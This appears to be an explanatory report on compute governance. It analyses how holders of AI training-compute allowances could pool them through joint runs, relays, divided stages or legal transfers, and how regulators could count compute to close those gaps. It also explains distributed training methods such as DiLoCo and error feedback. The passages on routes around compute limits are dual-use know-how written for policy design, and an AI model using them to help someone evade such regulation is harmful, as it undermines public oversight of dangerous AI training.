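# Pooling small compute allowances into one large AI training run

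## How compute allowances work and what pooling them means

A compute allowance is the amount of computing power that a rule lets one holder, such as a firm or a state, use for training AI models in a given period. Two or more holders form a pool when they use their allowances to train the same model. Both ideas belong to compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the specialised chips it runs on. Chips are convenient to regulate because they are physical objects, developers need thousands of them for a large model, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and that a single firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines.

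Regulators who ration compute want to keep any one holder from training a model above a certain size. Pooling may undermine that aim, because holders who each stay within their allowance can together train a far larger model than any of them could alone. How serious the problem is depends largely on what the rule limits.

### FLOP, runs and clusters

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of data. They usually measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI from the AI Futures Project, describes a FLOP as a single addition or multiplication that a program carries out. A training run is the whole process for one model, and its training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. Larger models need more compute, as do models that learn from images and sound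 as well as text. JOLT Digest (2026) adds that design choices and training methods can greatly raise or lower the total.

According to AI Futures Project, training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP, and training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25. Training compute therefore grew nearly 70-fold in three years. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the newest models close to 10^27.

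FLOP measure the total work in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of the chips that do it. People often confuse the two. A cluster, meaning a set of AI chips networked to work on one job, takes about 58 days to perform 5×10^24 FLOP if it sustains 10^18 FLOP/s. About a thousand Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, reach that speed on paper, but the developer needs more in practice because chips never work at their peak rate throughout a run.

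Until recently, the chips for one training run had to be close together and connected by very fast links, because they exchange results constantly. Newer low-communication methods let developers train separate copies of the model at distant sites and combine the results only occasionally. These methods turn pooling from a legal possibility into something allowance holders could do in practice.

### What a limit can attach to

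A compute threshold is a level of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. For international agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten define it as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and note that drafters can state it as a total in FLOP or as a speed in FLOP/s. Thresholds rest on the idea that compute roughly tracks capability. An allowance, unlike a threshold, belongs to a particular holder, covers a set period, and shrinks as the holder uses compute.

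Either kind of limit can apply to one training run, one cluster or one holder's total. Koopmanschap and Barten collect proposals for international agreements that would limit runs or clusters. The proposed limits for a run are 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Those for a cluster's computing capacity are 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, or as few as 16 H100s.

A limit on cluster size caps the size of a training run only if the run's duration is also fixed. Chips that together sustain 10^19 FLOP/s complete 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days. Sixteen H100s would need about twenty years, even at peak speed. Twenty such clusters could do it in one year if their owners found a way to train a single model on all of them without losing much efficiency because of the distance between them.

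The United States came close to limiting a holder's total compute with its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a cap on the advanced chips that each country in a middle tier, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", could import. Officials would have counted the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, and excluded chips below the performance level for export controls. The cap would have applied only to hardware imports, while other conditions governed how the chips were used. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, before its main requirements took effect.

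Suppose several holders train one model together, each using an amount of compute *c* no larger than its allowance *A*. The run's training compute is the sum of the *c*'s. If the limit applies to holders, inspectors compare each *c* with *A* and find no violation, however many partners there are. If it applies to clusters, they compare each site with the cap and again find no violation. They check the sum only if the limit applies to runs.

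A limit on runs is therefore much harder to defeat by pooling. Training compute includes everything that went into the model, whoever owned the chips, so copies that partners train separately and then merge count as one run. A partner who declared its copy as a separate small run would be making a false declaration, not using a gap in the rule. Regulators can also keep a limit on holders or clusters and close the gap with an aggregation rule, which requires adding several parties' shares together before comparing the total with the limit. Pooling thus defeats a limit when the limit applies to holders or clusters and nobody counts their combined compute.

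### The reference case: twenty holders

As a running example, twenty holders each have an allowance of 5×10^24 FLOP under a regime that treats any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as dangerous. Each allowance is a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4 and half the regime's threshold, so no holder can reach the threshold alone.

All twenty holders together have 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the danger line and five times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only about a tenth of that used in the largest recent runs. Two holders who combine their full allowances reach exactly 10^25, and a third takes them over the line. A regulator who watched only for all twenty pooling together would miss these much smaller groups.

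| What the limit attaches to | What inspectors compare | Result when all twenty pool |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, at most 10^25 FLOP | All FLOP spent on the joint model | 10^26 FLOP: ten times over |
| One cluster, with a cap on its speed or number of chips | Each site on its own | Every site complies |
| One holder, at most 5×10^24 FLOP | Each holder's own use | Every holder complies |

This regime prohibits the pool only if the law forbids training runs above 10^25. The drafters may instead have used that figure only to set allowances at 5×10^24, assuming that nobody with half the compute could build a dangerous model. In that case the pool is legal, and the assumption is wrong because people can combine their allowances.

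The total of 10^26 counts the operations that the chips perform, and a model trained across distant sites may gain less from them than from the same number performed in one building. The 10^25 limit is assumed for this example. GPT-4 crossed it in 2023, and developers have since gone far beyond it. Some real proposals use this limit, so it is a reasonable example, but the argument doesn't depend on its being the right danger line. If better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, as Koopmanschap and Barten think possible, a sensible line would move down over time and even smaller pools would matter.

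### Proposals for compute allowances

No global allowance scheme is in force, and the diplomacy of November 2026 did not create one. The declaration that the United States and nine partner countries signed that month concerns the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). When the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen a few days later, the result that the US Treasury Secretary singled out was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, but banning the sale of a given chip does not ration compute.

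The most ambitious proposal for compute allowances is *AI 2040* (2026), by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They present it as a recommendation, called Plan A, and say explicitly that it is not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka quote its permit scheme in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Under the scheme, countries confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. Companies bid for permits to build either one and can trade them freely, and the state pays the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

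These permits let a company add chips, but they don't themselves limit how many FLOP those chips perform. Growiec and colleagues, economists interested in inequality, see the scheme as roughly a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income, and think owners would find it harder to dodge than an ordinary tax because they pay before they build.

Bornstein and Bedi propose something closer to an annual ration, modelled on the markets where companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. A governing body gives "AI Allowances", measured in units of power, to every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Companies can sell what they do not need or save it for later years, and they pay heavy penalties if they exceed their allowance. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut energy use and help smaller companies, and they fear that a cap on all FLOP would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental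 to state-of-the-art research". Their scheme covers only inference, the running of finished models for customers, so a pool that trained a giant model would not use up any allowances.

Their arithmetic is still useful to anyone who wants to ration training. A company's allowance is the number of FLOP it uses, multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP and by an adjustment factor. Dividing the allowance by the company's own power per FLOP gives the number of FLOP it may run. With the factor set at 1, a company that exactly matches the benchmark can run as many FLOP as before, while one that needs a fifth less power per FLOP can run a quarter more or sell the surplus. Because the allowance grows with the FLOP a company uses, the cap is softer than the name suggests.

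Bornstein and Bedi then model a company that weighs better performance against a running cost *a* for each FLOP. Without the scheme, it uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) FLOP, where *k* describes how quickly performance improves with compute. With permits trading at a price *b*, it uses (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always less. The company's own allowance doesn't affect this amount, only how many permits it sells or has to buy. The proof assumes a permit price instead of deriving one from a fixed supply of permits, so it shows that a price on FLOP reduces their use, but not that the total would stay under a chosen level.

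Trading lets permits accumulate with the buyers who value them most, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use tradable allowances as a safety measure. In the reference case, a holder who bought the full allowances of two others could lawfully train a model of 1.5×10^25 FLOP without partners. A cap-and-trade scheme limits total compute, so limiting the size of the largest run requires a separate cap.

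### Pools, distributed training and compute structuring

The terms for training that happens in more than one place overlap. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest distinguishing them by control as well as geography. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates a run across several distant sites. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, and expect electricity shortages at single sites to push more companies to do the same. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and no central entity is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections.

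The second category is partly an aspiration, since Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol has yet removed central control completely. A run can be centralised because all the copies of the model synchronise through one server, or because an organisation assigns the work and watches the machines. In the slides for their talk, they mark the absence of a coordinator as still "to be achieved".

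A pool of allowance holders does not fit neatly under either heading. The twenty holders in the reference case are known organisations, perhaps governments, and not anonymous volunteers. They might well appoint one laboratory to run the project, and the engineering would then look like OpenAI's, with one coordinator and many sites. The difference would be who owns the chips and whose allowance the FLOP count against. Kryś and colleagues also sort runs by the number of parties and the number of locations, but they put only a question mark where many parties bring their compute to one place, which a pool could easily do.

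Kryś and colleagues' main worry about evasion is "compute structuring", in which an actor tries to escape oversight by dividing a training run into smaller workloads that run in parallel with different cloud providers. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a large sum into deposits small enough to avoid a report. Each provider sees only a fragment of the run. Kryś and colleagues think that low-communication methods make this much more feasible than before, but they do not know how likely anyone is to try it. They expect detection to be hard unless the providers share information.

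Pooling differs from structuring, though the traffic between sites may look identical. Structuring involves a single actor, and the limit already applies to everything it does. That actor commits an offence once its total exceeds the limit. The regulator's difficulty is factual, since it must connect scattered workloads to one customer. Identity checks on customers are the natural remedy, and Kryś and colleagues complain that work on them is moving too slowly.

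When twenty actors pool their compute allowances, each contributes an allowance that is really its own. They can declare every FLOP truthfully and publish their partnership agreement, and identity checks would only confirm that they are twenty separate actors. The regulator has nothing to detect unless a rule already counts their shares together, and it is not obvious that such a rule should always discourage pooling. Kryś and colleagues list real benefits of spreading training among many parties, including a counterweight to the concentration of power in a few companies and the use of private data that never has to leave its owner. Small states that could not afford a capable model alone might have excellent reasons to build one together.

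Pooling and structuring can also be hard to tell apart. A firm that sets up nineteen subsidiaries, obtains an allowance for each and uses them all to train one model is structuring, even if the arrangement formally looks like a pool. Distinguishing that firm from twenty independent partners requires evidence about ownership and control, which measuring the chips can't provide.

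## Four ways to combine allowances

Holders can combine their allowances by training one model together, passing a model from one holder to the next, dividing the stages of its development, or moving their allowances into one firm. These routes differ in what the partners exchange and who has the model at the end. Whether a regulator finds a violation depends on how it counts compute. The table assumes that the rules limit both each holder's compute and the compute used for any one model, and that the pool exceeds the per-model limit.

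| Route | Counting each holder's FLOP | Counting each training run separately | Counting everything in the model's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint run | Every holder complies | Over the limit, if the partners' copies count as one run | Over the limit |
| Relay | Every holder complies | Every turn complies | Over the limit |
| Division of stages | Every holder complies | Every stage complies | Over the limit only if the rule covers every stage, including the making of data |
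| Legal combination | The firm complies, because its allowance has grown | Over the limit | Over the limit |

### A joint run

In a joint run, all the holders train the same model at the same time. Each contributes chips, electricity, its own allowance and perhaps data that it would not show the others. Each site trains a full copy of the model, called a replica, on its own share of the data. At intervals, the sites exchange and average the updates to their replicas.

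Since every site works on a full copy, every partner ends up with the finished model. A partner who leaves halfway keeps the model as it stood at the last exchange. A regulator worried about misuse may care as much about twenty partners each having a copy as about the size of the run.

If each holder in the reference case has a cluster that uses up its allowance in 58 days, the twenty clusters together would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, ignoring losses from the distance between them. They would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold on the sixth day, while a pool of three would cross it after about 39 days.

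Even if chips enforce compute limits, a regulator still has to add up the FLOP used at all the sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that halts a training run when it is about to exceed its authorised compute, but lists task splitting as a remaining risk. Inspectors could address that risk only by coordinating their checks across distributed systems.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a cluster to include chips that their owners have networked "to perform workloads together", wherever the chips are. Under this definition, the twenty sites would form one cluster.

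### A relay

In a relay, one holder trains the model up to its limit and then passes it to the next, who continues the training. Each handover consists of files containing the model's parameters and the training software's record of recent adjustments. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes. The record makes the files several times larger, but they still fit on one portable disk. The partners need no fast network, and their sites exchange no steady traffic that could reveal the arrangement. Only the last holder has the finished model, so the others must trust it to send copies back.

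The main drawback is that twenty turns of 58 days take three years and two months, and better training methods would appear in the meantime. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. The twentieth holder's turn begins after three years, or four doublings. At that rate, it could start afresh with its own allowance and match a run that would have taken 8×10^25 FLOP at the beginning. The previous nineteen turns would have gained the partners very little, although they could have adopted some of the new methods along the way. A regime that also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would make long relays more worthwhile.

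Short relays are a more realistic worry. The third holder's first operation takes the total over the limit after only 116 days. A limit on run size does not prevent this if each turn counts as a new run, because each turn is only half the permitted size.

A single holder can also run a relay alone by training the same model over several periods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) defines a FLOP cap as a limit on the operations that an actor can use in a period of time, so the holder receives a new allowance when each period begins. In the reference case, it would cross the line in the third period. A regulator who wants to stop relays therefore has to add up all the compute used over the model's history, regardless of who used it or when.

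### Counting along a model's history

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. They leave out fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

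*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a loophole for a developer that has a model below a regulatory threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer instead fine-tunes the old model on general data. The original training and the fine-tuning each use less compute than the threshold, but together they exceed it. The example has one developer, but the arithmetic is the same if a second holder does the fine-tuning, which makes it a relay.

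One remedy is to count all fine-tuning, as the EU broadly does. Pistillo and Villalobos think this would cover far too much, because fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training and is very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They would rather count fine-tuning only when it is extensive enough to amount to retraining.

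To find that point, they use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. In their formula, the error on unseen text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measurements of the error vary by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be 95% sure that it is real. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded to 15%. By the same formula, a second holder who doubles the compute cuts the error by about 10%, so in any relay with equal turns, the second turn far exceeds the 2% threshold.

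The 15% figure marks where an improvement becomes detectable, which may not be where it becomes dangerous. It is also based on a law about pre-training, though it is used to judge fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Their estimate of typical compute use dates from 2023, when developers did much less reinforcement learning after pre-training than they do now. A threshold of this kind is probably necessary, but 15% is a rough first guess.

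For relays, the 15% test also depends on what the 15% is a percentage of. By the eighth holder's turn in the reference case, the model already contains 3.5×10^25 FLOP, and another 5×10^24 is only 14% of that. If the regulator compares each turn with the compute already in the model, it won't count the compute added by the eighth holder or any later one. The official total would stay at 3.5×10^25 FLOP while the actual total rose to 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by adding all the fine-tuning together before applying the test. Drafters would also need to specify that the comparison is with the first holder's share.

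Holders who join late have another problem, because the model they take over may be too small for the compute they add. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and developers usually increase both in step, so twenty times the compute calls for a model about four and a half times as large. Partners who plan the whole relay can start with the large model. Others can use model expansion, in which they copy a trained model's parameters into part of a larger one and then train the whole or only the new parts. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments, mostly on small and older language models, in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Because even a complete count of the FLOP would understate what an expanded model can do, they suggest halving the threshold for such models,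 or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come close to counting compute along a model's history. They interpret the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer who merges or averages the weights (parameters) of several models, or starts a new model from existing weights, must count the compute that went into those weights. Partners average weights in a joint run and start from existing weights in a relay.

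Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that amount by the middle of 2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. If a model's whole training history counted toward the limit, anyone who improved one of these models would be over the limit before doing any work. The draft therefore sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning any training run that follows a model's pre-training. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft is the only one that prohibits post-training above a stated amount.

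That ceiling would slow a relay considerably, since every turn after the first could add at most a tenth of a full run. But the draft bans "any post-training run" above the ceiling, which on a plain reading applies to each run separately. Ten further turns of 10^23 FLOP would therefore double the compute in the model without breaching it. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would still require an advance report with all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Stopping a relay would thus depend on the inspectors' judgement, and adding a cumulative limit to the text would give them firm grounds to refuse.

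### A division of stages

Partners can also divide the work by type. One holder pre-trains the model, while others fine-tune it, do the reinforcement learning or produce synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model. Whoever does the fine-tuning normally receives the weights, so at least two parties have a version of the model. The data producers supply only text, don't need to see the model, and may receive only money or a promise of access in return.

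Reinforcement learning is especially easy to split among separate groups of chips. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which many groups can do with little communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that adjusting the parameters could become a small part of total training compute, in which case limits on the speed of links between chips would barely slow the rest of the training. Kryś and colleagues also expect post-training to suit scattered machines, and some developers have already done reinforcement learning this way.

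A regulator who counts only the operations that adjust parameters would miss most of this work. The compute spent on synthetic data is even harder to count, because a finished model contains no record of it. The Commission's guidelines require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A partner in a pool could therefore keep its share out of the total by publishing its dataset.

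The gap widens when the partner contributes a teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of one or more existing teacher models. Pistillo and Villalobos classify distillation as model reuse, along with kickstarting, in which trained agents guide a student that may surpass them, and reincarnation, which uses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. They estimate that such methods let a developer match the teacher with as little as a tenth of the compute. In one kickstarting experiment, a student with several specialised teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42% higher.

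The tenfold figure is a high estimate. Some of the evidence for it compares the sizes of the teacher and student rather than the compute needed for equal ability, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the experiments were not designed to measure savings. They also report a more modest result, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones. Even that saving would make one allowance in the reference case equivalent to 1.25×10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, which is over the threshold. This estimate leaves out the compute used for the teacher, as do the Commission's guidelines.

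Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. The first treats a student as over the threshold whenever its teacher is. This would catch a developer who secretly trains a large teacher and releases only the small student. It would miss a pool in which nineteen holders each train a modest teacher within their allowances and the twentieth trains a student on everything the teachers produce, because no teacher crosses the threshold. The second remedy lowers the threshold for reused models by the amount they save. With a tenfold saving, the threshold in the reference case would fall to 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of a single allowance, and a holder who distilled almost anything would break the rule. Adding the teachers' compute to the student's would fit a pool better, but the developer would have to know and declare which models the student learned from. Another problem is that a published model's compute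 would count again in every student trained on it.

### A legal combination

The last route needs no new engineering. Holders sell or lease their allowances to one firm, or set up a joint venture that holds them. The parties exchange a legal right and usually money. The firm or the venture owns the model, and the former holders get whatever their contracts give them, which may not include access to the weights.

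As with tradable permits, a firm that collects all twenty allowances in the reference case stays within its enlarged limit, and only a separate cap on runs or on holdings would stop it. Adding up partners' compute can't expose the run because the firm has no partners, and if it trains in one building, there is no traffic between sites to monitor.

Buying an allowance gives a firm the right to perform operations but not the chips to perform them on. A firm that bought all twenty allowances but used only its own cluster would need more than three years, as long as the full relay. If the sellers also leased it their chips, it could run all twenty clusters at once and finish in 58 days, but the clusters would be as far apart as in a joint run. To avoid both the delay and the distances, it would have to move the chips to one site. Drafters therefore have to decide whether a firm can transfer an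 allowance without the hardware. If it cannot, each transfer leaves shipments or rental contracts as evidence.

Legal combinations are the easiest of the four routes to detect, provided transfers take effect only when the regulator records them. The regulator's register would show which firm was collecting allowances before it had trained anything. Leases are harder to follow, because a holder can rent out computing time while the allowance stays in its own name. The rules must specify whose allowance the FLOP count against. If they count against the chip owner's allowance, a customer could rent from all twenty holders and use 10^26 FLOP without holding any allowance.

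Joint ventures also raise the question of whether a new company gets a new allowance. Twenty holders can form 190 pairs. If each pair could set up a venture and claim another 5×10^24 FLOP, the ventures would hold 9.5×10^26 FLOP in total, more than nine times what their parents started with. The simplest solution is to give a joint venture only the allowance that its parents give up.

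## Training one model on machines that are far apart

Of the four routes, only a joint run needs distant sites to work on the same model at the same time, although a firm that leases its sellers' chips without moving them has the same engineering problem. Chips inside a data centre exchange results over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while partners in different countries may have only one gigabit per second between them. What they can train together depends on how often their copies of the model must exchange data and how small they can make each exchange.

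### Data-parallel training

Developers train a language model in a long series of steps. In each step, the chips read a batch of text, usually several million tokens (words or pieces of words), and predict each token from the ones before it. The software combines the errors into a single number, the loss, and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

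In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and divide the batch between them. Each group computes a gradient from its part of the batch, and the groups average these gradients before updating any parameters. The average equals the gradient one machine would compute from the whole batch. Every group then applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

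The groups have to synchronise at every step because a gradient describes the loss around one set of parameter values. Once two copies of the model have different values, a gradient from one is only approximately right for the other, and the error grows as they drift apart. Developers could reduce the number of exchanges by taking fewer steps with larger batches. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, points out that this brings diminishing returns once batches pass a critical size.

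### Sending an update over a slow link

A model with 70 billion parameters has one gradient value per parameter. At 2 bytes each, one update is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a 1 Gbit/s link.

The computing takes far less time than the wait for the link. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, and Epoch AI gives 4 million tokens as the batch size for both GPT-3 and the open model Falcon-180B. One training step on the 70-billion-parameter model with that batch therefore takes about 1.7×10^18 FLOP. A holder in the reference case, whose cluster sustains 10^18 FLOP/s, finishes the step in about 1.7 seconds. If it then waits 19 minutes for the link, its chips work for less than 0.2% of the time.

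Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule of thumb, a model is trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For this model, that is 1.4 trillion tokens, or 350,000 steps. One reference-case cluster could do all the computing in just under seven days, so the sending times below show which arrangements are practical.

| How often the sites synchronise | Compression | Sending time per step | Sending time over 350,000 steps |
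|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | None | 19 minutes | 12 years |
| Every 30 steps | None | 37 seconds | 5 months |
| Every 30 steps | 100-fold | 0.4 seconds | 1.5 days |

Synchronising every 30 steps still leaves the chips idle most of the time, because the machines spend 37 seconds sending data for every 1.7 seconds of computing. Compressing the data 100-fold as well cuts the sending time to less than a quarter of the computing time.

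These figures count one transfer of each update, but a site also has to receive the combined result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts both directions in a more demanding example. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each update of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at 4 bytes per value, and the whole run would last 5,000 years.

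The 70-billion-parameter run uses about an eighth of one allowance in the reference case, so nobody would need a pool for it. But the sending time and the computing time per step both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the ratio between them stays the same for larger models.

### Local SGD

The simplest way to synchronise less often is to let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then average the copies. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, which updates the model by subtracting the gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) gave one of the first thorough mathematical accounts of it.

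Suppose there are *K* workers, which in a pool would be the sites. Worker *k* has its own copy of the parameters, xₖ, and computes its own gradient, gₖ. The learning rate is η. On most steps, each worker updates only its own copy:

xₖ ← xₖ − ηgₖ

On every *H*-th step, the workers also average their copies and continue from the result:

xₖ ← (1/*K*) × the sum over all workers *j* of (xⱼ − ηgⱼ)

If *H* is 1, this is ordinary data-parallel training. If *H* equals the length of the whole run, the workers average once at the end, a case that Stich's analysis does not cover.

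Stich proved that *K* workers can reach a given accuracy in about a *K*-th of the steps one worker would need, the same speedup as synchronising at every step, provided that *H* grows no faster than √(*T*/(*Kb*)). Here *T* is the number of steps each worker takes and *b* is its batch size. His proof treats the average of all the copies as a single training run and bounds how far each copy can stray from it. The mean squared distance is at most 4η²*G*²*H*², where η is the learning rate and *G* is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. Doubling the interval *H* between synchronisations therefore quadruples this bound, while a smaller learning rate reduces it.

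Under this condition, a pool with four times as many workers has to synchronise twice as often. The proof applies only to convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. For non-convex problems, Stich cites a stricter result by other researchers, in which the interval grows with *T*^(1/4) and shrinks with *K*^(3/4). Four times as many workers would then have to synchronise almost three times as often. These results give the scaling of the interval but leave out the constants, so developers have to find the right interval for a given model by experiment.

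### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, adapts local SGD to language models with two main changes (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, *DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind, 2023). First, each site trains with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which adjusts the step size for each parameter according to its recent gradients. Second, when the sites synchronise, they treat the average change in their copies as a gradient and feed it to another optimiser, instead of simply averaging the copies. With *k* sites, the method works as follows.

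1. All sites start from the same parameters, θ(0). These can be random or come from a partly trained model.
2. At the start of round *t*, each site *i* copies the shared parameters: θᵢ ← θ(t−1).
3. Each site then makes *H* **inner updates** on its own share of the data. For each one, it draws a batch, computes the gradient gᵢ at its current parameters and updates its copy: θᵢ ← AdamW(θᵢ, gᵢ).
4. Each site calculates how far it has moved: Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ. This difference is its outer gradient.
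5. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/*k*.
6. Each site makes the same **outer update**, which uses a running record of past changes, *m*: first *m* ← β*m* + Δ, then θ(t) ← θ(t−1) − α(Δ + β*m*).
7. The sites return to step 2 and repeat until training ends.

Sites communicate only in step 5. Each exchange is as large as one in ordinary data-parallel training, but it happens once every *H* steps. The outer update uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that an outer learning rate α of 0.7 and a momentum β of 0.9 worked reliably. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 makes the outer update plain averaging, which performed poorly in their tests.

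The experiments used models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, trained on web text. In the main one, a 150-million-parameter model trained on one site for 24,000 steps, then on eight sites for 64,000 more, with the sites synchronising every 500 steps. The table gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. The times exclude communication.

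| Method | Compute | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight sites, synchronising every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight sites, DiLoCo every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One site, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data-parallel training on eight sites while communicating 500 times less. But a single site that used the same compute to run eight times as many steps did better than DiLoCo. In effect, DiLoCo uses extra chips to shorten the run, and some of the compute produces less learning than it would have in sequence. Douillard and colleagues attribute this inefficiency to the outer updates, which act as if the batch were too large.

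Adding sites beyond eight helped little. Perplexity fell only from 15.02 with eight sites to 14.96 with 64, even though the larger group used eight times the compute because each site took the same number of steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derived scaling laws from later experiments of this kind.

Partners in a pool may want to train on private data that differs between sites. DiLoCo reached about the same final quality whether the sites had similar or different kinds of text. Perplexity rose by at most 2.1% when each site had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, and by 2.9% when the sites synchronised every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

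The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that leading models at the time had about a thousand times as many parameters. They expected averaging the sites' changes to harm larger models less, but had not tested this. Others have since used the method on larger models, including the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1.

### Compression and error feedback

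DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges, and compression reduces the size of each one. Quantisation writes every value with fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the values, usually the largest, and treats the others as zero. Epoch AI notes that both degrade the updates and that developers often compensate with error feedback, in which a site stores what it did not send and adds it to the next update.

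For site *i*, let eᵢ be the part it has not yet sent and *C* the compression. At each synchronisation the site does three things:

1. It adds the remainder to the new update: uᵢ = Δᵢ + eᵢ.
2. It compresses the sum and sends cᵢ = *C*(uᵢ).
3. It keeps the difference for next time: eᵢ ← uᵢ − cᵢ.

Suppose a site can send only whole numbers and one parameter's update is 0.4 every time. Without error feedback, the site rounds 0.4 to zero at every exchange, and the parameter never moves. With error feedback, the site adds each rounding error to the next update, so the information is delayed but not lost. It first sends 0 and keeps 0.4. The next sum is 0.8, so it sends 1 and keeps −0.2. After five exchanges it has sent 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, the same as five updates of 0.4.

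Quantising from 16 bits per value to 4 saves only a factor of four, well short of the 100-fold saving in the example, so the site would also have to leave out most of the values. If it sends one value in 70, it needs 4 bits for the value and between 7 and 8 to record its position. It then sends about 12 bits instead of the 1,120 needed for all 70 values at 16 bits each, a saving of nearly 100-fold.

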